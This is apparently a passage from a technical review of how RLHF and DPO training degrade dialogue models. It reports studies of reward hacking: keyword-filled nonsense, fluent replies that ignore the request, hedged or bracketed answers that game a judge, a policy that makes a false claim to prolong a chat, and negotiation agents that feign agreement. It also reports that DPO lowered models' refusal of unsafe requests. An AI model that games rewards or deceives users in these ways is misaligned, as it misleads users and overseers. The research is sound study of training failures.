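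For the second change, they added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000 or so. Each new pair compared a high-scoring reply that had none of the known habits with a reply that had at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved and then declined, but the habits behind the decline were mostly different. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.5% for the old reward model and 78.6% for the new one, so this common test did not indicate how either would perform in training.

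### Penalties that follow the policy

Their own remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties during training as new habits appear. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores. It looks for faults in the replies that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the others. It can propose one new penalty at a time, and needs evidence from at least two different conversations. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the current list. The reward becomes

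$$r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that reply } y \text{ triggers})$$

A reply that opens with filler and asks three questions in a row could lose a full point, which would outweigh a small bonus for a bad habit. The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The policy trained with penalties ended at 3.80 on MindEval, compared with 3.37 without them, and also peaked higher, at 3.92. Its reward model score near the end was lower, averaging 0.92 compared with 1.00, as expected if part of the other policy's score had come from bad habits. Replies opening with "Okay" increased at first, as they had in the run without penalties, and declined only after a penalty covered them. The method can only respond to faults that the policy already shows.

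GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and rated the conversations, which could have favoured the penalised run. Two other LLM judges rated the same conversations and also scored the penalised run higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points near the end, compared with GLM's 0.45. But no psychologist rated the trained policies, and the main comparison uses only one run of each kind. The training conversations and the reward model are private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the counselling experiment exactly. Both runs used on-policy replies and nearly the same algorithm, so the experiment isolates the effect of the penalties and does not compare scalar reward maximisation with DPO.

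### Broken sentences and fluent replies that miss the request

The most obvious damage is to the text itself. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, the model strung technical and space-related words into meaningless sentences, with phrases such as "adaptive aeronautical nebulae" and "celestial gardens". The reward model had presumably learned to associate these words with knowledgeable answers, so the policy could raise its score by using them without explaining anything.

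A different run of the same model failed on coherence. A user asked it to compare the prices of a trip to the Caribbean and a trip to Las Vegas. The reply praised the Caribbean's beaches, restaurants and golf at length, in good English, but did not compare the prices. Both examples were selected and come from an appendix, and Fu and colleagues do not report how often either kind of failure occurred.

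They tested a way of limiting the reward, called Preference as Reward. For each prompt, the reference model also writes one or more replies, and the policy's reward becomes

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

averaged over the reference replies. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new reply beats the reference one. A lead of three points earns 0.95, and doubling it to six adds less than 0.05, so the policy has little to gain from the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable.

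After one pass through the training prompts, the policy trained on the raw score had a length-controlled win rate of 0.1% on AlpacaEval against the supervised starting model. With the limited reward, the win rate was 70.8%. On MT-Bench, where a judge marks answers out of 10, the starting model scored 4.56, PPO with the raw score 1.93 and PPO with the limited reward 5.06. Limiting the reward can therefore prevent a severe breakdown, but these results do not measure keyword-filled text or missed requests separately. They also come from a fixed stopping point. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run, and that its main benefit was a longer period in which to stop training safely.

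Some of the breakdowns came from unstable training rather than reward hacking. With the larger Gemma2-9B, raw PPO first raised its score without improving its win rate, but then the score collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. A policy that exploits its reward model should keep a high score. Fu and colleagues attribute the instability to PPO's value model, which predicts very large rewards poorly. Limiting the reward helps with this too, which may explain why it made less difference to GRPO, which has no value model.

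Their GRPO runs also give an indirect comparison with DPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and used the same comparisons to train DPO and fit the reward model. The GRPO policy's win rate against the starting model fell from about 68% to 52% as its reward score rose, and limiting the reward kept the win rate near 62%. DPO finished at about 74%. But with Qwen3-4B, raw GRPO reached about 84% without a lasting decline, ahead of DPO (about 77%) and GRPO with the limited reward (81%). The algorithm was not the only difference, because DPO trained on a fixed set of replies while GRPO generated its own.

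### Replies that depend less on the conversation

The Caribbean reply is one example of a wider failure, in which the policy settles into patterns that score well in many conversations and its replies depend less on what the user wrote. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this inside the network in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, which represent it as a long list of numbers. Miao and colleagues define energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the final layer, minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it.

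Energy loss grew during PPO training in all the models they tested. It was especially high in replies that GPT-4, given a list of common faults such as redundancy and excessive caution, identified as reward hacking. To measure relevance, they compared a reply's perplexity with and without the conversation as context. The conversation should make a relevant reply much easier to predict but make little difference for a stock reply. Replies with very high energy loss scored low on this measure.

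They also prove that higher energy loss, up to a certain threshold, lowers an upper limit on how much information a reply can carry about its context. Past that threshold, more energy loss raises the limit. Even below the threshold, the proof does not show that replies become less relevant, because relevance can stay the same when its upper limit falls.

Their remedy, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward when a reply's energy loss differs from the supervised model's for the same prompt. In tests with Llama 3 8B on one set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's replies to those of PPO without a KL penalty in 68% of comparisons, and preferred PPO's in 12%. When PPO had a KL penalty, the split was 51% to 20%. With Mistral 7B, EPPO and KL-penalised PPO were almost even on prompts that test harmlessness, at 36% and 34%. GPT-4 also flagged far fewer of EPPO's replies as reward hacking.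 Miao and colleagues did not report whether EPPO raised their relevance measure, so the evidence that it restores coherence is indirect.

A length penalty made PPO more stable, but the win rate still declined late in training, because faults such as excessive caution do not depend on length.

### Monologues and very short replies

Policies can also produce turns whose length or content no longer suits a conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. In one approach, an LLM judge gave each generated reply up to one point for being similar in meaning to the reply in the transcript and up to one for including all the same information, and GRPO maximised the total.

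The judge's reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the policy wrote out its reasoning first, but the replies became less like human conversation. Some were long monologues full of worries and reassurance, and others repeated recent turns word for word. The policy also learned to put several alternative replies in brackets. These tricks make sense given the reward, because a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to include whatever the real speaker mentioned.

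Training on the judge's reward also worsened an independent measure, the average log-probability the model gave to the real human replies. This fell from -3.56 in the starting model to -4.4 after training, and to -10.2 after training with written reasoning. Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the human originals, and the judge-trained models won none of the comparisons.

Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy learned new ones. The tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but cost and rate limits kept them from training with it. A better judge might have slowed the decline, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the small judge.

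Training on the real replies instead of the judge's scores worked. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the average log-probability to -1.72 and the win rate against human replies from 36.5% to 47.25%. A version in which the model first wrote out its reasoning, and was rewarded when this made the real reply more probable, reached -1.24 and 49.75%. A win rate of 50% would mean that annotators had no overall preference for the human reply. This method suits imitation of human conversation, where the right answer is in the transcript, but it does not help developers who want an assistant to write better replies than the people in their data.

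Other rewards can make replies too short. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to reduce sycophancy, which they define as changing an answer under social pressure or ignoring the evidence provided. Their reward came from a separate model that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. In early runs, the policy learned to write brief, non-committal replies, and the average length fell below 60 tokens by step 400.

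A short hedge neither supports nor contradicts much, so the replies in a group of four could earn almost the same reward. Mohsin and colleagues explain that the training signal then disappears, but GRPO may instead have been amplifying noise if the rewards were not exactly equal. In either case, the reward would do little to move the model back to fuller answers.

They made two changes together. They first fine-tuned the model on replies it had given without social pressure, then ran GRPO with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, four times the usual setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Replies from Llama 3.1 8B then averaged about 271 tokens. When they removed only the supervised stage, the model's answers shifted more under pressure, scoring 0.118 instead of 0.031 (lower is better). They did not report reply length for that run, so it is unclear how much each change helped prevent the collapse.

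### Good next turns and short conversations

A reply can be fluent and relevant and still make the rest of the conversation worse. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, using a reward for keeping the user talking. They fine-tuned a language model to simulate the user, training it on chats between players and characters in an online game. After each reply, the simulator estimated the probability that the user would end the conversation, and the policy's reward was 1 minus that probability.

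In one example, a user says they wish the world would blow up tomorrow. The policy trained with ordinary GRPO jokes about watching the fireworks together, and the estimated risk of the chat ending is only 14%. The policy later claims to have saved the user's office address. When the user asks where the office is, it can only answer "somewhere on planet Earth", and the user leaves. GRPO had rewarded each turn for its immediate effect, so it did not penalise the joke or the false claim until the user challenged them.

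The policy trained with Peng and colleagues' method first asks whether something awful has happened. The risk of the chat ending is then 22%, and it later rises to 63% before falling to 17% once the policy reaches a topic the user enjoys. The method estimates such delayed benefits by simulating several continuations of each reply. It then calculates the reply's reward by giving 30% weight to the immediate reward and 70% to the average reward at the ends of those continuations.

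Exploring every continuation would take far too much computation, because the number of continuations multiplies with each turn. The method therefore simulates more turns early in a conversation than near its end. With the paper's settings for a ten-turn conversation, it simulates five turns after the first reply and only one near the end. Each simulated turn branches into two, so five turns produce 32 endings.

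Conversations with simulated users lasted 3.91 exchanges on average before reinforcement learning, 4.11 after GRPO and 5.23 with the new method. Five people also each held 20 conversations with every model. Their conversations were longer with the new method than with GRPO, but by much less (4.95 exchanges compared with 4.60). Part of the gain with simulated users may therefore come from habits that suit the simulator better than real people.

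The human ratings also suggest that longer conversations were not much better. On a scale from 1 to 4, fluency was 3.00 with both training methods, and consistency rose from 3.01 to 3.08. Engagingness was 2.77 with the new method, compared with 2.72 for GRPO and 2.79 for the supervised model trained without reinforcement learning. The new method made the policy less short-sighted, but conversation length remained an imperfect measure of quality.

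### Why a KL penalty protects fluency better than coherence

The KL penalty, the most common safeguard, heavily penalises garbled text because almost every token is unlikely under the reference model. Suppose a reply has 30 tokens, each a thousand times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of a thousand is about 6.9, so the log ratios sum to about 207. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is more than 10 points of reward, and few reward model errors would be that large.

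A fluent habit incurs a much smaller penalty. If the policy raises the share of replies opening with "Okay" from 1% to 60%, each of those replies is penalised by about 0.2 points, because it contains one unusual choice and the rest can be just as probable as before. Averaged over all replies, including those without the word, the penalty is about 0.1 points.

Irrelevant replies can also incur only a small KL penalty, for the same reason. Suppose the reference model would answer the question about Caribbean prices with general praise for the region once in a thousand times, and the policy learns to do so every time. The penalty is about 0.35 points however long the reply is, because each sentence about beaches and golf is quite predictable once the reply has taken that direction. The KL penalty still protects coherence somewhat, since the reference model's probabilities depend on the conversation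 and are lower for irrelevant answers. But the penalty remains small when a reply goes off course at only a few points and continues in ordinary prose.

The penalty's strength also matters. Fu and colleagues used a setting of 0.005 in their main PPO runs. At that setting, the garbled reply in the example would lose only about one point, which may help explain how nonsense survived in their training. When they compared settings of 0.01 and 0.1, the stronger penalty lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate. None of these experiments measured fluency and coherence separately at several penalty strengths, so the difference in how well the penalty protects them is inferred from the formula and still needs a direct test.

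A KL penalty strong enough to prevent every bad habit would also prevent useful changes. Mohsin and colleagues point out that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, PPO with a KL penalty avoided the late decline of plain PPO, but its win rate improved less than EPPO's. Gandhi and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made training on human replies collapse when the model wrote out its reasoning, and they removed it. They had not tested this in a controlled comparison. One possible reason for the collapse is that the penalty held the policy close to the starting model, whose replies were unlike ordinary human speech.

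## How training on pairs degrades dialogue

DPO training can raise the implicit reward without improving the dialogue, or while making it worse, even though DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit.

### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

Suppose a policy offers the stranded passenger the Wednesday flight with probability 0.20 and gives just an apology with probability 0.10. (Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) The starting policy is also the reference model, and $\beta$ is 1. The table shows two possible results of training on this pair.

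| | Before training | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.273 |
| Rejected reply | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.027 |
| All other replies | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

In the first result, the preferred reply has half its old probability and the rejected reply has a tenth of its own. The implicit rewards are -0.69 and -2.30, so the gap is 1.61 and the recorded choice has a probability of 83%. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.182, but 0.19 of probability has gone to replies that no one compared. The second result has the same loss because the preferred reply is again ten times as likely as the rejected one.

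Several research groups, including Pal and colleagues (2024), had already noticed this effect. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied which replies gain the probability that the preferred reply loses. They call it benign if those replies are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

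| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

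When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes", but when they had similar meanings, some of it shifted to the opposite answer.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Three words have fixed positions on a line, with "Never" at -2, "No" at -1 and "Yes" at 1. Each word's probability is proportional to $e^{hw}$, where $w$ is its position and $h$ is a number that training can change. When $h$ is 0, each word has a probability of one third. Raising $h$ to 1 makes "No" 2.7 times as likely as "Never", as the training pair requires, but "No" falls to 11% and "Yes" rises to 84%, because "Yes" lies further along the line in the same direction. Real models represent tokens as vectors with thousands of dimensions. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified account of training, the other tokens that gain most are those whose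 vectors align best with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

For longer replies, the model's internal representations of the two replies also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from these representations and used it to select groups of 512 pairs from a chat dataset. Groups with higher scores had more displacement, while in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred replies became more likely. The number of edits separating two replies did not predict displacement in these tests, although Pal and colleagues had suggested that pairs with similar wording cause it.

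In the pairs with the highest scores, the rejected reply was often longer than the preferred one. Developers who choose short preferred replies to keep a model from becoming wordy may therefore cause more displacement, though Razin and colleagues did not test this.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

If the lost 0.19 goes to other ways of offering the Wednesday flight, the passenger loses nothing. Some fall in the likelihood of preferred replies is normal during training. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these replies before DPO begins, so the model produces them roughly as often as they occur in the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the average log-ratio of the preferred replies is then approximately a negative KL divergence. The average starts at zero and falls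 as the policy moves away from the reference model.

For example, suppose half of the preferred replies offer a new flight and half offer a refund, and the reference model writes each kind half the time. If the policy shifts to 80% new flights and 20% refunds, the average log-ratio falls from 0 to -0.22, although the policy still writes only preferred replies. In summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality first improved as the preferred summaries became less likely, and declined only after their likelihood fell further.

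Small changes in token probabilities can also compound into a large change in the probability of a whole reply. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% less probable, the reply becomes about 38,000 times less probable, but a reader might notice little difference in the text the model writes.

The kind of harm depends on where in the reply the change occurs. Changing one early word can turn "No" into "Yes", so that the reply is fluent but contradicts the conversation. For the text to become garbled or repetitive, poor tokens would have to become likely at many points, or at a few points from which the model does not recover. This follows from the way models write one token at a time, but Razin and colleagues did not measure fluency, coherence or repetition. They also did not establish where the probability goes in ordinary conversation.

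"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports that training models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse far less often. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a judge preferred refusals to other replies. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so most pairs set one refusal against another, like "No" against "Never". DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model was trained on its own replies, so the drop could not have come from using another model's replies.

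### Why replies get longer

Training can also amplify small biases in the data. In HH-RLHF, the preferred replies are only about 5% longer than the rejected ones on average. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on this data with DPO, and its replies were about twice as long as those in the data. The increase was larger with a smaller $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

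One reason is that length is an easy feature to learn. If longer replies win slightly more often, making replies longer is a simple way to fit many pairs at once. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features.

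DPO also adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a reply. If every token is 5% more probable than under the reference model, the total is about 0.98 for a reply of 20 tokens and 3.9 for one of 80. The longer reply has four times the implicit reward for the same change per token. *Length normalisation* divides the total by the number of tokens, which gives the two replies equal rewards. SimPO, a common method of this kind, uses the average log-probability per token, drops the reference model, and requires the preferred reply to lead by a set margin. Length normalisation removes the longer reply's automatic advantage, but a model can still learn from the data that people prefer longer replies.

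Park and colleagues instead added a length penalty. Inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, they add

$$\alpha\,(\text{length of preferred reply} - \text{length of rejected reply})$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a preferred reply that is 30 tokens longer adds 0.3. At the start of training, this weakens the update by about 15%, while a preferred reply that is 30 tokens shorter strengthens it by about as much. The policy therefore learns less from preferences that length might explain.

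On HH-RLHF, policies with the penalty and a small $\beta$ wrote replies about as long as those of a standard policy with $\beta$ at 0.5, but had win rates nearly 20% higher. Because the lengths were similar, the tendency of the judge, GPT-4, to favour long replies cannot easily explain the improvement. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents another modified loss and reports better performance with replies 10% to 40% shorter. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length penalty changed the balance between quality and distance from the reference model, but quality still declined when policies moved too far from it.

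### Decline within one pass through the data

Rafailov and colleagues measured that decline on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models with seven values of $\beta$ and three losses, including DPO. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used for reward maximisation fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in the same measure of distance had a similar error. Policies with a weak constraint performed best after training on a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as their KL divergence grew. The smallest model showed signs of decline almost immediately.

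This resembles the damage from maximising a learned score, even though the policy had not written any new replies for a reward model to score wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the fact that many policies fit the same pairs equally well, and some of them favour replies outside the data, as in the earlier unseen-reply example. They also trained a tiny network on routes through a branching tree, using three example routes and one preference. Training moved a large amount of probability to routes outside the data, though results varied considerably between DPO runs.

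During DPO training, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who watches only these two measures could continue training long after the best stopping point, so someone needs to judge newly generated replies during training.

IPO, another of the losses, penalises the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target. Unlike DPO, it discourages gaps that are too large as well as too small. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference model and declined less, especially at the largest size.

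The main results are for summaries. A smaller test of DPO on HH-RLHF dialogue, using Gemma2-2B, also showed over-optimisation, but it measured only overall win rates. None of these experiments compared DPO with PPO, so they do not show which method deteriorates sooner.

### One misleading comparison

Some of the damage can start with chance errors in the data. Suppose raters compare the flight offer (A) with the apology (B) 99 times, and A wins 72 times. One more rater compares A with the remark about Lisbon's weather (C) and picks C. With the earlier rewards of 2 for A and 0 for C, raters would pick C about 12% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model.

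The other 99 pairs contain no information about C. A fully flexible policy can therefore keep lowering the DPO loss by raising C's probability relative to A's, until C has nearly all the probability. The data include C, unlike in the unseen-reply example, but the only comparison involving C is misleading.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) describe two types of reward hacking in *Sail into the Headwind*. In Type I, a poor reply with little data looks good by chance, and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a good reply with little data looks bad by chance. For example, if the starting policy already writes a good reply, A, most of the time, but the data contain only one comparison with A, which it loses, training makes the policy worse.

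They prove that both failures can occur with only three possible replies, even if the policy can never make one reply more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, DPO has at least about a 10% chance of falling short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 in the Type I case and by more than 0.1 in the Type II case. Staying close to the starting policy does not prevent either failure, because even a small change to the policy can be harmful.

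The proofs cover IPO and SimPO as well as DPO. They do not show that scalar reward maximisation is better, and a reward model fitted to the same pairs would also learn from the misleading label.

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER-DL, has two parts. The first, POWER, uses the average log-probability per token and adds a supervised term that makes preferred replies more likely. In the example with 100 pairs, C's single win is then weighed against 72 examples in which people preferred A. POWER finds the best available policy in the Type I case that Rashidinejad and Tian analyse, but still fails in the Type II case.

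The second part, dynamic labels, addresses Type II. Each pair's label gradually moves from the recorded preference towards the value that would leave the policy unchanged. The policy learns common comparisons before their labels have moved far, but for rare ones the label moves first and the policy stays near its starting preference. The proof depends on how often each pair occurs. Almost every exact pair in chat data occurs only once, so the evidence that the method helps dialogue comes more from the experiments than from the proof.

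### Conservative DPO before online training

Developers sometimes use DPO first and then train the policy to maximise a learned score on fresh replies. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a high $\beta$ in the first stage makes the second stage less safe, even though it should keep the policy near the reference model.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general chat preferences, using $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each policy on maths problems to raise the average score from three small reward models, and separately checked whether its answers were correct. To measure reward hacking, they divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and added up the positive gaps over training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the most conservative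 policy ($\beta = 2.38$) showed the most reward hacking.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from three settings without error bars. The gap was negative for most of training, so accuracy was ahead of the reward on this measure, and the totals exclude those periods. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about -3 million, which could come from dividing by a starting accuracy close to zero. The penalty in the second stage also increased with $\beta$, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of conservative DPO.

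The proposed mechanism does not fit the results well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\beta$ makes a policy's choices less varied and therefore easier to push into the reward models' errors. But their measure of variety was nearly the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in their appendix also concludes that a higher $\beta$ increases variety, which contradicts the claim it is meant to support.

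A high $\beta$ may not make the second stage safe for dialogue, so it is better to test that stage directly. A useful experiment would vary only the DPO setting, repeat each run, and have people judge the conversations, because maths accuracy does not measure whether replies have become repetitive or no longer follow from what the user said.

### How well the remedies work

Rashidinejad and Tian compared several remedies on Llama 3 8B. They used prompts from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, with either existing pairs or pairs the model wrote before training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4 Turbo.

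| Method | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own pairs | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| DPO with length penalty | 11.0 | 33.7 | 18.7 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 43.0 | 10.6 | 36.6 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
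| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

POWER-DL had the highest score in every column, and without dynamic labels its scores were 2 to 4 points lower. SimPO beat DPO in three of the four cases, but in the fourth its win rate on Arena-Hard was 26.8%, compared with 38.4% for DPO. It is hard to credit SimPO's gains to length normalisation alone, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a margin. Park and colleagues' length penalty did not improve on DPO in any column, and IPO resisted over-optimisation on summaries but was not reliably better at chat.

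The supervised term lowered the score in three columns, but in the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding it stopped the refusal rate from falling. Filtering the data raised refusals more than the supervised term did. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Most of the pairs they removed contained two refusals or two non-refusals.

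Filtering out similar pairs suits tasks where good and bad replies clearly differ. In ordinary dialogue, the preferred reply may be only slightly more polite or better adapted to the user, so the filter could remove the distinctions that developers want to teach. Razin and colleagues did not measure how filtering affected these qualities.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, DPO gained a lot from fresh pairs, but the refusal experiment shows that using a model's own replies is not enough if the two replies in a pair are too alike. The refusal experiment also sampled its pairs only once, before training, so it does not show whether repeated sampling and judging would have corrected the model once it began to comply with unsafe requests. Rashidinejad and Tian's results do not show this either, because their runs with the model's own pairs also used replies sampled before training, and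 started from a much stronger chat model than their other runs.

Standard DPO compares two complete replies, so it does not directly identify which words made one better. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TBPO, a token-level method that compares the next token in the preferred reply with the next token in the rejected reply at each position. The two replies may already have different beginnings, so TBPO also corrects for how promising each beginning is. It averages the loss over these positions and stops at the end of the shorter reply.

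They tested Llama 3 8B on 200 held-out HH-RLHF conversations. TBPO had higher length-controlled win rates than DPO and three other methods under two LLM judges, and its replies were shorter. The supervised starting model wrote the longest replies, unlike the one in Park and colleagues' experiment, so DPO does not always make a model wordier. On MT-Bench, many comparisons between TBPO and its strongest rival were ties, but TBPO won most of the rest.

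TBPO also reduced the loss of variety. On 100 general prompts, DPO's replies to the same prompt were more alike than TBPO's, and TBPO used a wider range of words. These measures can detect a policy that keeps giving nearly the same answer, but varied replies may still be incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues did not report separate ratings for coherence, and LLM judges made all the dialogue-quality comparisons.

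## Conversations with a checkable outcome

After a conversation about a cancelled flight, the airline can check its records to see whether the passenger has a seat on a flight that reaches Lisbon by Thursday. A negotiation ends in a deal with a known value, and a sales conversation ends in a price. In these cases, developers can reward the policy for the result itself, so there is no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. But the result is known only at the end of the conversation, and it doesn't measure how fluent or coherent the replies were.

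### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Early negotiation agents showed the effects of rewarding a conversation's outcome without rewarding its language. In a task that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017, two agents divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent has private values for the items and can learn about the other's only by talking. After the conversation, each separately enters the division it thinks they agreed on. If the entries are compatible, each agent receives the value of the items it gets. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

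When a negotiation model is rewarded only for the deal it reaches, gibberish earns the same reward as English that leads to the same deal. Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, explain that a model trained against another model could score well by sending uninterpretable sequences of tokens that had not appeared in its partner's training data. Models also learned to repeat one demand until the other side gave in. Lewis and colleagues had tried to limit these problems by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on human negotiations.

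Yarats and Lewis traced the problem to using the same parameters to choose a proposal and to phrase it, so they separated the two. One network sorts every message in the human dialogues into one of 50 codes, choosing the code that best predicts the next message and the eventual deal. Messages with different wording but the same effect therefore tend to share a code. Another network learns to turn a code and the conversation so far into a sentence, and a third learns to pick the next code. Reinforcement learning then changes only the network that picks codes, so the reward cannot alter how the model phrases a given proposal.

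Training all the model's parameters with reinforcement learning produced high rewards but made the model worse at predicting human dialogue, as measured by perplexity. Training only the choice of codes raised the reward and kept perplexity close to its starting level. With this method, the same message appeared more than once in 1% of conversations, compared with 12% when all the parameters were trained and supervised updates were added.

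The effect on human ratings was smaller. In 1,415 conversations, people negotiated with a model or another person and rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. Reinforcement learning raised the hierarchical model's average score from 5.42 to 6.26 and lowered its language rating from 3.68 to 3.60. An ordinary network's score rose from 5.30 to 6.01, and its language rating fell from 3.56 to 3.52. Human negotiators scored 6.64 and were rated 3.85.

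The highest score against people, 7.45, came from planning instead of further training. Before each message, the hierarchical model simulated how the negotiation might continue after several candidate messages and sent the most promising one. Some planning models also learned to feign agreement. When offered two hats, they would accept the deal and then restate it with three. This worked against other models, but Yarats and Lewis expected it to frustrate people. Rewarding the deal can therefore encourage fluent replies that contradict the conversation, as well as odd wording.

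### Comparing whole conversations

Many conversations don't end in a price or deal, but a judge can still read two finished conversations and say which went better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) introduces MTPO, a training method based on these comparisons.

They argue that judging one turn at a time is misleading because the value of a turn depends on what follows. A car dealer's high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. The benefit of a clarifying question may also appear only in later turns. Training over several turns does not solve this if each reply still gets its own score, as in the counselling runs by Baldo and colleagues.

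MTPO values a reply by the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to another conversation generated by the same policy. Suppose the airline's assistant can offer the Wednesday flight immediately or ask whether the passenger could leave from another airport. Conversations that begin with the offer win 55% of their comparisons. If the assistant asks, 70% of passengers say yes, and those conversations win 80% of the time. Conversations with the other 30% win 45% of the time. MTPO therefore values asking at 69.5% and offering the flight at 55%, although a judge who saw only the question might have rated it lower.

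The rival conversation starts from the user's opening message, not from the current turn. A reply therefore counts as good only if it leads to a better conversation than the policy usually has, including conversations that took a different path. With $s$ for the conversation so far and $Q(s,y)$ for the value of reply $y$, each round of training changes the policy as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\;\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;\, e^{\eta\, Q(s,y)}$$

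The last factor favours replies that lead to winning conversations. The other two keep the policy close to the reference model and to its own previous version. $\eta$ is the step size, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, which is also part of $Q$. Without the penalty, a step size of 1 would multiply the odds of asking rather than offering by about 1.16.

Lang and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the Nash equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty included. Their experiments used a simpler update without the pull towards the previous policy, so the proof does not strictly cover the version they tested.

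The experiment compared MTPO with a multi-turn form of reward maximisation. Both methods trained on fresh conversations with nearly the same algorithm, including a value model, but they differed in how they scored each finished conversation. In reward maximisation, a Bradley-Terry reward model gave it a fixed score. In MTPO, a preference model took two conversations by the current policy and estimated the probability that one would be preferred to the other. Like the comparative judges in role-playing dialogue, MTPO derives a score from a comparison and trains the policy to raise it, so it is not a form of DPO.

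### A teacher without a score and a dealer with one

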